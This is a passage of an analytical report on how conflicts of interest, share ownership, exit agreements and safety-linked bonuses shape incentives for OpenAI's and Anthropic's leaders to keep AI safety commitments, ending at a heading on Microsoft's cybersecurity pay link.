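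Adam D'Angelo is the only outside director left from the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The others all joined after Altman returned. Counting the directors who joined after the chief executive is less useful at firms whose founders still run them, including Anthropic and Meta, because nearly every director there did. At those firms, the relevant question is who appointed the directors. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic appoints most of its board, and Mark Zuckerberg in effect appoints Meta's. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors, but nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the directors largely choose one another.

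Correlations of this kind can't show whether independent directors themselves make a difference. If a firm's shares fall when a director resigns, for example, the director may have left because trouble was coming. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, avoided this problem by studying directors who died suddenly, since such deaths have little to do with a firm's prospects. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director died. The fall was smaller when the director had served for a long time or had joined under the current chief executive, which fits the findings on co-opted boards.

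In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Bebchuk and Hamdani make a legal argument and present no new dataset. A controlling shareholder can usually elect and remove the independent directors, which gives them reason to please the person they are meant to watch. Bebchuk and Hamdani propose giving public investors a say in electing or removing some directors, and having those directors review decisions in which the controller has a conflict. Their reasoning applies directly to founder-controlled firms, but their remedy protects minority investors, who may want a risky launch as much as the founder does.

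The empirical papers look at pay, dismissals, investment and share prices, mostly at ordinary companies, and none of the studies measures safety. It is reasonable to infer from them that formal independence overstates how willing a board is to challenge its chief executive, and that friendships and appointments deserve attention. They don't show that an independent board will make a firm more cautious. Nguyen and Nielsen found that shareholders value independent directors, but a director who is good at protecting shareholders may oppose a delay that would cost them billions.

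### Mapping the outside interests of OpenAI's leaders

Altman owns no direct stake in OpenAI, although he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). His wealth comes mainly from other companies. During Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine firms that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that the stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $633 million in the payments firm Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

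The map below covers two of those nine firms, Helion and Cerebras, and adds the interests of three colleagues: Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board.

| Person and firm | Interest | OpenAI's dealings with the firm | Recusal or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Helion (fusion power) | About $1.65 billion, roughly a third of the firm | Power agreement in 2024; later a right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035 | Says he recused himself; left Helion's board in March 2026 |
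| Altman, Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | Contract worth more than $20 billion; $1 billion loan | No recusal reported by Reuters |
| Brockman, Cerebras and Helion | Cerebras stake below 5%; Helion stake of unclear size | As above | Disclosed both stakes in testimony |
| D'Angelo, Cerebras | Stake below 5%, of unclear size | As above | Unclear |
| Taylor, Sierra (AI customer service) | Chief executive | Partnership; payments unclear | Unclear |

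Helion is by far the largest of these conflicts. Altman invested $375 million in Helion in 2021 and chaired its board for years. His stake equals about two fifths of the $4 billion fortune Forbes attributes to him. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal.

More recently, Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous figure (Mint, carrying a Wall Street Journal investigation). OpenAI refused. Helion then raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion in a round led by Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI (Inc. Russia). If Altman's stake rose in line with these valuations, ignoring dilution from new shares, it would have been worth about $10.7 billion under his proposal and about $4.7 billion after the actual deal, so OpenAI's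 refusal would have cost him around $6 billion on paper.

That is good evidence that people at OpenAI could turn Altman down, but it is less clear that they kept him from benefiting. OpenAI still signed the agreement for up to 50 gigawatts, and Helion cited that contract while raising money. It is hard to tell how much the contract added to Helion's valuation.

OpenAI's supply contract with Cerebras is enormous, but Altman's $3.2 million stake in the chipmaker is less than a thousandth of his estimated wealth. OpenAI could receive up to about 10% of Cerebras, partly in return for the loan and partly if Cerebras keeps a high enough valuation (Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026)). At the offer price, a tenth of the company was worth about $4 billion. OpenAI therefore stood to gain far more than Altman did from a rise in Cerebras' shares, which makes it less likely that he backed the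 contract for personal profit. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for D'Angelo and Brockman because they don't have the figures.

Brockman's position also raises a question of loyalty. *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* reports that he owned Cerebras shares while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company. Altman had also given Brockman a share of his personal family office. The American Bazaar quotes an email in which Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, told Musk that this could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam". Birchall worked for a rival, so his opinion isn't neutral, but Delaware judges would look at the gift itself. Brockman is an officer rather than a director, which matters because a board relies on officers for independent information about the chief executive.

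Evidence on Taylor is thinner. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* describes Sierra as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", but that doesn't establish how much money changes hands. Under the Nasdaq business test, payments from OpenAI to Sierra would be measured against Sierra's revenue, and payments from Sierra to OpenAI against OpenAI's much larger revenue. Taylor could therefore pass even if Sierra depended heavily on OpenAI's models. Mint reports that some OpenAI shareholders have privately suggested him as Altman's successor, which could make him either more willing to criticise Altman or more careful about appearing to want the job.

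### Official inquiries and OpenAI's answers

After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's new board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and adopted a stronger policy for handling them. The board has not published the details of the policy or the committee's findings. In May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Altman for documents on both, and for a briefing by 22 May (Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026)). OpenAI did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

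Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public. The SEC declined to comment. A coalition of more than 60 civic groups asked California's attorney general to investigate the Cerebras contract, calling the leaders' stakes "evidence of self-dealing" (Hoodline's *OpenAI Bosses Face Sacramento Heat Over Cerebras Chip Ties* (2026)).

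OpenAI's main public defence came from Taylor, who testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports this testimony and also notes that Comer had supported Musk's work for the government. Taylor's testimony is useful evidence that the board knew about the investments, but it would be more persuasive alongside the policy and the committee's findings.

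The jury in Musk's lawsuit rejected his claims on 18 May because he had sued too late, and did not decide whether they were true (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict neither clears Altman nor counts against him. The case then headed for appeal, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested* describes its central claims as unresolved.

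### What recusal leaves out

Under questioning, Altman said his recusal from the Helion deals had covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms" (GeekWire). That left him free to suggest the deal, praise the company and discuss related plans with the people who would decide. He also said he spent a "huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing an energy company's board.

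Altman used the word "recusal" even more loosely when describing a 2024 deal with Reddit. His stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year. He took part in negotiating the $200 million data agreement, with other people in the room, and the board approved the final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal" and said the board had wanted him there because he knew the background best. The board may have had good reasons to include him, but someone who helps negotiate a deal has not recused himself from it in the ordinary sense.

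A chief executive can also influence staff without giving any instructions. According to Mint, some OpenAI employees avoided an internal chat channel about the proposed Helion investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court. Others had doubts about Helion's technology. A formal recusal does little for staff who know what their chief executive wants and depend on him for their careers.

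A stricter recusal would bar the conflicted person from proposing the deal, lobbying for it or voting on it. People whose pay and jobs don't depend on that person would lead the talks, and the board would record any contact with that person. Outsiders can ask a firm whether its policy contains such terms. OpenAI's unpublished policy might, but Altman's description of his own recusals suggests that they have not always been this strict.

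### Conflicts over money and conflicts over safety

The Helion proposal was a potential financial conflict of interest, the kind that disclosure and recusal are designed to handle. If OpenAI had overpaid, Altman would have gained at its expense.

Conflicts over safety are different because the director and the firm may both gain from a rushed launch, while outsiders bear the risk. Under SB 21, a benefit that a director shares with all stockholders is not a material interest. Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations goes further. Under that statute, owning the firm's stock does not by itself create a conflict when a director weighs profit against the public purpose. A director can therefore pass every legal test and still have a strong financial reason to break a safety promise.

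At OpenAI, Brockman's financial conflict deserves more attention than Altman's. Brockman's stake is worth about $30 billion, so a delay that cut its value by 1% would cost him about $300 million. Altman would lose little directly. The attorneys general complained that Altman's interests have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". That is a reasonable worry for an investor, but it may be an advantage for safety, since having no stake gives him one less reason to rush.

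Altman's stake in Helion gives him a conflict of interest, because Helion would benefit if OpenAI kept needing much more electricity. A three-week delay would hardly affect that demand, but a long halt to building larger models might. His outside holdings are therefore a bigger concern for promises to stop development than for promises to repeat a test before launch.

The same distinction applies at Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings and executives, so neither would pass Nasdaq's tests, and a court would consider the family tie in any dispute over pay. Dario Amodei's stake of nearly $20 billion is a more serious conflict for safety decisions, but it would not count under the exchange's rules. Reed Hastings has far less at stake in his own shares, but the possible $300 million purchase by his charitable fund should also be listed as a conflict, because a director may care about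 a fund he established even if he can't spend its money.

Recusal is of little use when the conflict comes from owning shares. If everyone with shares stepped aside from a launch decision, few people who understood the model would be left to make it. A firm can instead give a veto to people without shares, or reduce what the decision-makers stand to lose. To judge whether either would be enough, an outsider has to estimate how much the decision-makers' wealth changes with the share price.

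## Measuring what executives and staff stand to gain from their shares

Researchers usually measure this exposure with two numbers, delta and vega. Delta is the change in a person's wealth when the share price moves by 1%, so someone with a high delta gains from whatever lifts the price. Vega is the change in wealth when the price's annualised volatility rises by one percentage point. People with a high vega also gain from uncertainty, because an option pays off after a large rise and its holder can let it lapse after a large fall.

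### Counting the shares

A table in a US prospectus lists the shares that each director and top executive "beneficially owns". Under securities rules, these include every share the person can vote or sell, plus any they could acquire within 60 days. The table can therefore include shares whose value belongs to someone else. It leaves out most unvested awards, which are those the employee hasn't yet met the conditions for owning.

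Anthropic's amended prospectus gives Dario Amodei 245,259,100 Class A shares, according to Financial Express. On that count, each $1 on the share price would be worth about $245 million to him. This is slightly too high. Some of the shares belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants, and Amodei only votes them. He also sold some shares in the offering. Financial Express gives the figures needed to correct the count:

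| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed for Amodei before the offering | 245,259,100 |
| Minus shares he only votes | 4,621,120 |
| Minus shares he sold | 3,378,378 |
| His own holding afterwards | 237,259,602 |
| Options within that holding | 2,185,400 |
| Restricted stock units within that holding | 639,500 |

Each $1 change in the share price is therefore worth about $237 million to him. One per cent of the $83 offer price is 83 cents, so his delta is about $197 million.

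Anthropic's seven founders each sold the same number of shares, and these make up all 23,648,646 shares that the company lists as coming from existing holders. At the offer price, each founder received about $280 million before fees and kept almost 99% of their holding.

The next step is to compare the ownership table with the firm's record of grants. Financial Express reports that Amodei received 992,500 options in June 2025 at an exercise price of $2.38, and 1,431,490 in February 2026 at $17.66. Together, the two grants exceed the options included in the table by about 239,000. That gap equals two twelfths of the newer grant, as expected if those options vest monthly through 2026 and the last two batches fell outside the 60-day window.

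The table leaves out most of Amodei's RSUs. He received about 4.6 million in three grants during 2025 and 2026, and the table includes fewer than 640,000. The other four million are worth about $331 million at the offer price if he stays long enough to receive them. Adding all the unvested awards would raise his delta only from $197 million to about $200 million, but for a recently hired executive, the same omission could hide most of the stake.

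Share splits can cause larger errors. Mint reported, from an earlier version of the filing, that finance chief Krishna Rao received 1.4 million options when he joined. The public filing lists 14 million. The tenfold difference suggests that Anthropic split its shares between the two versions, so multiplying the old option count by the new share price would miss nine tenths of the grant.

Annual pay is a poor guide to a founder's incentives. Amodei's 2025 package was $17.96 million, which Mint placed in the middle ranks for heads of large technology firms. A 0.1% move in Anthropic's share price changes his wealth by more than that.

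### Adding the options

For shares and RSUs, delta is the number held times 1% of the price, and vega is zero. Options need a pricing model, and researchers generally use the Black–Scholes formula. For a share that pays no dividends, each option adds

delta = 0.01 × S × N(d)

vega = 0.01 × S × φ(d) × √T

d = [ln(S / K) + (r + σ² / 2) × T] / (σ × √T)

Here S is the share price, K the exercise price, T the number of years the holder is likely to keep the option, r the interest rate and σ the yearly volatility of the share price. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d, and φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d. The table below assumes T = 5, r = 4% and σ = 60%. These values are illustrative, since a newly listed share has almost no price history.

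| Exercise price | Delta per option | Vega per option |
|---|---|---|
| $2.38 | $0.83 | $0.002 |
| $17.66 | $0.81 | $0.11 |
| $83 (a new option at the offer price) | $0.66 | $0.53 |

Amodei's vega is about $130,000, less than a thousandth of his delta. For practical purposes he is an ordinary shareholder, and an outsider can learn almost nothing about his appetite for risk from his options.

Rao's case is less obvious, because about 98% of his listed holding is options. Financial Express gives an exercise price of $1.30 for his 2024 grant. Anthropic's shares would have to fall by more than 98% from the offer price before those options were no longer profitable to exercise, so they behave almost exactly like shares. When the exercise price is close to the market price, options protect their holder from further losses after a much smaller fall. Anyone Anthropic pays in new options from now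 on would have that protection, but the people who run it today have much less of it.

An executive who hedges, for example by buying a contract that pays out when the shares fall, has a smaller delta than the ownership table suggests. Anthropic bans its executives from hedging their shares or using them as security for loans. It can also reclaim pay if it restates its accounts, but Financial Express does not mention a similar power after a breach of a safety commitment.

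### The founders' 80% pledge

Excluding the 80% that the founders have pledged to charity, Amodei has about 47 million shares. Each $1 rise in the share price is then worth about $47 million to him, and his delta falls to about $39 million.

Anthropic's founders could still keep the money they have pledged to give away. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, quotes the prospectus as calling the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders could also give away most of their money without giving up much power. A founder who keeps 2% of the Class A shares they held at the offering still helps decide how to cast the founders' controlling vote (Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

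Even a founder who fully intends to give the money away may want a high share price, because more can then go to charity. Let w be how much the founder values a dollar given away compared with a dollar kept. The delta that matters for the founder's motives is then

full delta × (0.2 + 0.8 × w)

Amodei's delta is $39 million if w is zero, $118 million if w is a half, and back to $197 million if w is one. For someone this rich, w could well be close to one or higher. The fifth he plans to keep is worth about $4 billion, and another $100 million would hardly change his life but could do a lot of good as a donation. Outsiders can probably learn more from the pledge about what Amodei would do with the money than about how much he wants the price to rise.

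On the other hand, a donor who cares about the public should also care about the harm a rushed launch might do. The pledge is some evidence that the founders value things other than their own wealth, though it would be stronger evidence if it were irrevocable. An irrevocable gift would also reduce their interest in the share price once the charity had sold the shares, because later price changes would not affect the size of the gift.

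Anthropic's corporate giving is another reason for its leaders to want a higher share price. The company put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and Canelakes reports that the board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could next add shares at about $124.50 a share, when 2% of Anthropic would be worth more than $40 billion. A director who owns almost no shares but cares about the fund could have a strong reason to want the price above that level.

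### Directors, trustees and a chief executive without shares

The same calculation for other people with authority at Anthropic gives a very wide range. All the figures below use the offer price.

| Person | Listed holding | Effect of a 1% price move | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, finance chief | 9,497,900 | $7.9 million | 1.9 million RSUs from 2026, less any already counted, and unvested options |
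| Vas Narasimhan, director | 176,050 | $146,000 | Future awards |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | 9,410 | $7,800 | His charitable fund's possible $300 million purchase |
| Yasmin Razavi, director | 0 | $0 | Shares held by Spark Capital's funds |
| Each trustee | 0 | $0 | Nothing, since trustees may not hold shares |

Of the zeros in the prospectus table, Razavi's needs the most careful reading. She is a general partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm whose funds own Anthropic shares, and she formally disclaims ownership of those shares. Partners in venture firms normally receive part of their funds' profits, so she probably gains when Anthropic's share price rises, but an outsider can't work out how much from the table.

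Outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in RSUs, so their stakes will grow slowly unless they buy more shares. Trustees receive $400,000 a year in cash, plus $25,000 for the chair, and Financial Express reports that their pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or the company's actions. Their delta is therefore zero. A trustee might still want to keep a well-paid position, but demanding a launch delay would threaten it only if someone could remove the trustee for doing so.

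Sam Altman, who makes OpenAI's first decision on a launch, owns no direct stake in the company, so he has much less money directly at stake than Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic. But Altman's colleague Greg Brockman would lose about $300 million if his shares fell 1%, which is 1.5 times what Amodei would lose.

An executive who holds no shares also has one less reason to be cautious. If a bad launch ruined OpenAI, Altman would lose his job and much of his reputation, but no shares. He may also expect equity in future, because OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, confirmed in 2024 that the board had discussed giving Altman some. When an executive's wealth doesn't change with the share price (a delta of zero), outsiders should therefore look harder at other motives, such as status, power and the wish to be first.

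### A loss that stops at the stake

Delta gives equal weight to gains and losses. But because of limited liability, shareholders normally cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a firm causes harm greater than its own value, other people bear the rest.

Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone is judgment-proof if they can't pay the full damages a court might award against them. Suppose a person spends x on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, h is the harm and y is the most the person can lose. Society does best when the person minimises

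x + p(x) × h

but under strict liability, where whoever causes an accident pays for it, the person minimises

x + p(x) × y

If a person's assets (y) are worth less than the harm they could cause (h), each dollar they spend on precautions saves them less than it saves everyone together, so they spend too little. Shavell found that this also encourages people to take up dangerous activities. A negligence rule can work better because a person who takes the required care owes nothing, but it also fails if the person has too little to lose.

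In an invented example, a firm worth $100 billion can launch a model now or wait three weeks. Launching now adds $2 billion to its value if nothing goes wrong. There is a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm and destroys the firm, whose entire value goes to compensate the victims.

| | No accident (99%) | Accident (1%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | +$2 billion | −$100 billion | +$0.98 billion |
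| An executive with 2% | +$40 million | −$2 billion | +$19.6 million |
| Everyone, including shareholders | +$2 billion | −$1,000 billion | −$8 billion |

On average, the executive gains from a launch that leaves society as a whole much worse off. Shareholders gain if the chance of an accident is below about 2%, but society gains only if it is below about 0.2%. A safety commitment is most useful when the chance is between those two figures, but in that range the decision-makers' shares give them a reason to break it.

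A more valuable firm has more to lose. Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion exceeds the harm in this example, so in principle it could pay in full. But victims may not be able to prove which model harmed them, and the accident could wipe out most of the value they hoped to claim. Executives also have a personal reason to be careful, because they live in the world their models affect. Calculations from a prospectus don't include this incentive.

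### Evidence on equity pay and risk

Comparing pay and risk across firms can be misleading because a board that already wants a bold strategy may choose to pay in options. In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) avoided this problem by studying multi-year pay plans. Firms often set option grants several years ahead, so the number of new options can jump when one plan replaces another, for reasons that have little to do with the firm's prospects that year. They found that 10% more new options made the firm's share price about 3% to 4% more volatile, mostly because the firm borrowed more.

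This is the best causal evidence here that options encourage risk-taking. It concerns new options with exercise prices at the market price, which have a high vega. It is weaker evidence about founders with ordinary shares. Heavier borrowing is also a very different risk from releasing a model too early.

The timing of pay may matter more for a three-week delay. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) used the dates on which chief executives' shares and options vest. Boards had usually set those dates years before, so the dates were unlikely to reflect the firm's current opportunities. In years when more of the chief executive's equity was due to vest, research spending grew more slowly and the firm was more likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a narrow margin. The design makes it less likely that a lack of good projects explains both results, though it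 isn't a true experiment.

Like research spending, testing a model for longer costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all. This makes the dates when Anthropic's shareholders can first sell worth watching. Canelakes reports that most existing holders can't sell for up to 180 days after the offering, or until mid-May 2027, although the ban could end sooner after first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares, with some becoming available around the 180-day mark. If Anthropic loosened a safety rule shortly before one of these dates, the timing would deserve an explanation.

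*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) is the study closest to the subject of safety. It examined product recalls and found that firms had more safety problems when their chief executives received more of their pay in options. The link was weaker for founders and for chief executives who had served longer. This is a correlation, and firms with riskier products may pay differently. The study is still useful because it measures harm to customers, which most research on executive pay leaves out.

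*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found that banks did no better in the 2008 financial crisis when their chief executives' wealth was more closely tied to shareholders' returns, and may have done worse. The chief executives generally had not sold their shares before the crisis, and they lost heavily. This suggests that owning a lot of stock did not help them see the danger.

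In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann counted the money that executives had already taken out of two of the failed banks. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. Both groups received well over the value of the shares they held at the start of that period, so they came out ahead even after the banks collapsed. Neither study shows that pay caused the banks' risk-taking, but together they suggest checking what executives have already cashed in as well as what they still hold.

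### The case for large stakes

There is a reasonable argument that a founder with billions in one company will be especially careful. Most investors can accept that a few firms will fail because they can spread their money over hundreds, but the founder's fortune depends on one. *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2011), a study of European companies by Faccio, Marchica and Mura, found that firms took more risk when their largest owners had spread their wealth more widely. The weaker link between stock options and product recalls among founders also fits this argument.

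Amodei meets most of its conditions. He kept nearly all his shares, can't hedge them and can't sell most of them for up to a year. Anthropic's shares fell from $97.17 at the close on the first day of trading to $87.64 at the close on 23 November, which reduced the value of his shares by about $2.3 billion.

The argument that large shareholdings encourage caution is strongest for dangers that would lower the firm's value and that the owner can foresee. A large stake is a good reason to expect Anthropic to guard against the theft of its models or a fault that drives away customers. It gives much less assurance about harms that fall on outsiders or that nobody could trace to one firm. The founders' share sales in the offering also weaken the argument a little, because someone with $280 million in cash before fees and tax would still be rich if their remaining shares became worthless.

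### Staff shares before and after a listing

Staff run the safety tests and are often the first to know when a firm may not keep a safety commitment. Many also own shares. While a firm is private, it largely decides when they can sell, to whom and at what price.

In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of current and former staff with at least two years' service, at a maximum of $2 million each (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). Staff who sold in another sale in April 2026 received $25.90 a share, less than a third of the offer price seven months later. Those who kept their shares did far better, which may have made them more reluctant to put further gains at risk.

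Selling shares makes employees more independent. They lose less if a launch is delayed, and they have money to live on if they object and lose their job. A person with $2 million in the bank can resign more easily than one with $10 million in shares they aren't allowed to sell. After the lock-up ends, Anthropic's staff will be able to sell on the open market, although trading rules may still limit when. The company also plans to let staff spend up to 15% of their pay on shares at a 15% discount, so some will build new stakes while others sell theirs.

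Charitable giving can also increase staff members' exposure to the share price. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. If an employee with 10,000 shares pledges 5,000 and gets the three-for-one match, charities receive 20,000 shares. A $10 fall in the price then costs the employee $50,000 and the charities $200,000. An employee who cares about the charities' money as much as their own therefore has two and a half times the exposure they had before pledging.

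### OpenAI's former exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign unusually strict agreements, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. People who leave a company usually give up only the awards they haven't yet earned.

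Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he lost confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

In the inequality from earlier in this report, q is the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach. It depends partly on former staff, who are among the few people who can tell outsiders that a firm has broken a promise. If a former employee has $2 million of vested equity and sees a one-in-two chance of losing it for speaking out, the expected cost of speaking out is $1 million. Fewer people will then speak out, so q will fall and executives will expect a smaller penalty for breaking the promise.

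Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature makes his explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the terms. Even if OpenAI never used the clause, the threat of losing equity could have kept people silent.

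OpenAI soon told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban applied to both sides, and said it would remove such terms from its standard papers. That dealt with the most direct threat, but former staff still depended on OpenAI for chances to sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that the company had changed its rules so that current and former staff could take part equally in its share sales. OpenAI is still private, so its staff can't sell on an exchange if the company changes those rules again.

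## Judging pay that is tied to safety targets

A founder's existing shares are hard to take away, so a common proposal is to offset the incentive they create with a bonus that executives lose if they neglect safety. Much of the evidence comes from bonuses for environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as lower emissions or fewer injuries. Cohen, Kadach, Ormazabal and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, suggest that linking managers' pay to a firm's public pledges may make those pledges more credible.

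Whether tying pay to safety targets makes a firm's commitments more credible depends on the terms. An outsider should ask what the firm measures, who scores the result, how much of the executive's total pay depends on it, how long the firm holds the money back, and whether it can reclaim the money later.

### How a bonus can draw effort away from safety

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the main difficulty in a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the standard example, a school that pays teachers by test scores gives them a reason to spend less time on anything the tests leave out.

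Suppose an executive at an AI firm divides their effort between passing a fixed set of safety tests, which the board can count, and searching for dangers nobody has written a test for, which it can't. The argument then goes as follows:

1. On a flat salary, the executive does some of both, out of professional pride or concern about the risks.
2. A bonus for passing tests makes effort on the tests more rewarding, so the executive puts in more of it.
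3. Time and attention are limited, so the executive spends less on the search.
4. The firm gains from the extra testing but loses whatever the search would have found.

Let v be the value to the firm of one more unit of effort on the tests, u the value of one more unit on the search, and k the amount of searching the executive gives up for each extra unit of testing. In a simple version of the model that leaves out luck, the best bonus for each unit of testing is

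v − k × u

If v is $3,000, u is $5,000 and k is 0.2, the best bonus is $2,000. If k rises to 0.6, the best bonus falls to zero, and above that any bonus does more harm than good. In the full model, the best bonus is also smaller when results depend heavily on luck, because people want extra pay for bearing risks they can't control.

Sometimes the tasks complement each other. Better records of what a model does, for example, help with both known and unknown dangers. In that case k is negative, and a bonus for one kind of work encourages the other.

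Revenue is easy to measure, and executives already have strong financial reasons to increase it. Holmström and Milgrom's result therefore suggests that a board worried about safety might do better to weaken the rewards for growth than to add a reward for safety. A board can do this with a hired manager, but it is much harder with a founder who already owns the shares.

Executives can also improve the numbers on common safety measures without improving safety. A bonus for fewer incidents rewards leaving incidents unrecorded as well as preventing them. A bonus for passing evaluations encourages a firm to choose easier tests, or to try less hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. If Anthropic had offered a bonus for keeping the acceleration of AI research below a factor of two, the bonus would have depended on the gap between two and METR's figure of 1.97, which came from the company's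 own estimates.

### Transocean's safety bonus

In 2010, the oil drilling company Transocean tied a quarter of its executives' annual bonus to safety, measured by how often incidents happened and how severe they could have been. On 20 April that year, its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees.

The company nevertheless told shareholders the following spring that, by its statistics, 2010 had been its best year for safety. The formula would have paid 115% of the target safety bonus, but because of the deaths, the pay committee set the severity part to zero, which left about 67%. After public criticism, the executives gave their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

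The statistics may well have been accurate. An injury rate across a large workforce mostly reflects falls, cuts and other common accidents, so a single explosion barely changes it. BP had made a similar mistake before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was managing the risk of explosions and leaks acceptably.

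An AI firm can easily count minor failures, such as a chatbot giving a forbidden answer. But that count would include no catastrophe in almost every year, including the year before one happened. Transocean's pay committee could correct its formula, but only after people had died, and it still paid out two thirds of the safety bonus.

### What happened when firms paid for environmental and social goals

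Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, studied 97 of the largest US companies, of which 52.6% used some ESG measure in their chief executives' 2020 pay (Conversable Economist, *Qualms about linking executive pay to social goals*, 2023). They object that these measures cover only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, which invites the multitask problem, where executives neglect what isn't measured. They also found that outsiders could rarely tell whether the measures gave executives a useful incentive or simply raised their pay.

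*ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) found that 315 S&P 500 firms (63%) included an environmental, social and governance (ESG) component in executive pay, mostly in the annual bonus, according to shareholder filings from the 2023 season. Of the 247 firms that disclosed results, only six (2%) missed all their ESG targets, while executives missed all their financial targets 22% of the time.

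That gap probably overstates the difference a little, because a firm with many small ESG targets is less likely to miss every one. But Badawi and Bartlett also found that meeting the targets was not associated with better ESG scores from outside raters, and that firms with this kind of pay faced more opposition in shareholder votes on executive pay. They conclude that weak governance explains the high success rate better than exceptional performance does. ESG scores are rough and may miss some real improvements, but they are unlikely to miss most of them.

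Results for emissions are more encouraging. *Feet to the Fire*, a paper in Stanford's Closer Look series, cites a study by Cohen and colleagues, which found that firms across several countries cut their emissions after linking pay to climate goals, with no detectable effect on operating performance or share prices. Firms that already planned to cut emissions may have been more willing to adopt such pay, so the results could overstate the effect of the bonuses.

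*Implicit versus Explicit Contracting in Executive Compensation for Environmental and Social Performance* (Michaely, 2024) helps to explain the mixed record. Explicit targets were associated with better results where a firm could measure the outcome precisely, as with emissions. For goals that are harder to measure, such as community engagement, implicit arrangements worked and sometimes did better than explicit ones. Much of AI safety looks similarly hard to measure, which is a reason to let directors use their judgment when they set a safety bonus, although the bonus's credibility then depends on whether the directors who score it can be trusted.

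Even a well-measured target can be too easy to meet. JD Supra reports that payouts tied to carbon targets at 50 of Europe's largest listed companies averaged 86% in 2022. Most executive pay also covers only one to three years.

Ira Kay, a founder of the pay consultancy Pay Governance, defends ESG bonuses against Bebchuk and Tallarita's criticism. He argues that boards use them because looking after customers, staff and other groups is essential to a company's success (Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans*). That is plausible for many goals, but less convincing for a safety commitment that is supposed to hold even when breaking it would be profitable. Kay's firm also has an interest in the question because it advises boards on pay, and its clients include Microsoft's compensation committee.

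### Microsoft's link between pay and cybersecurity

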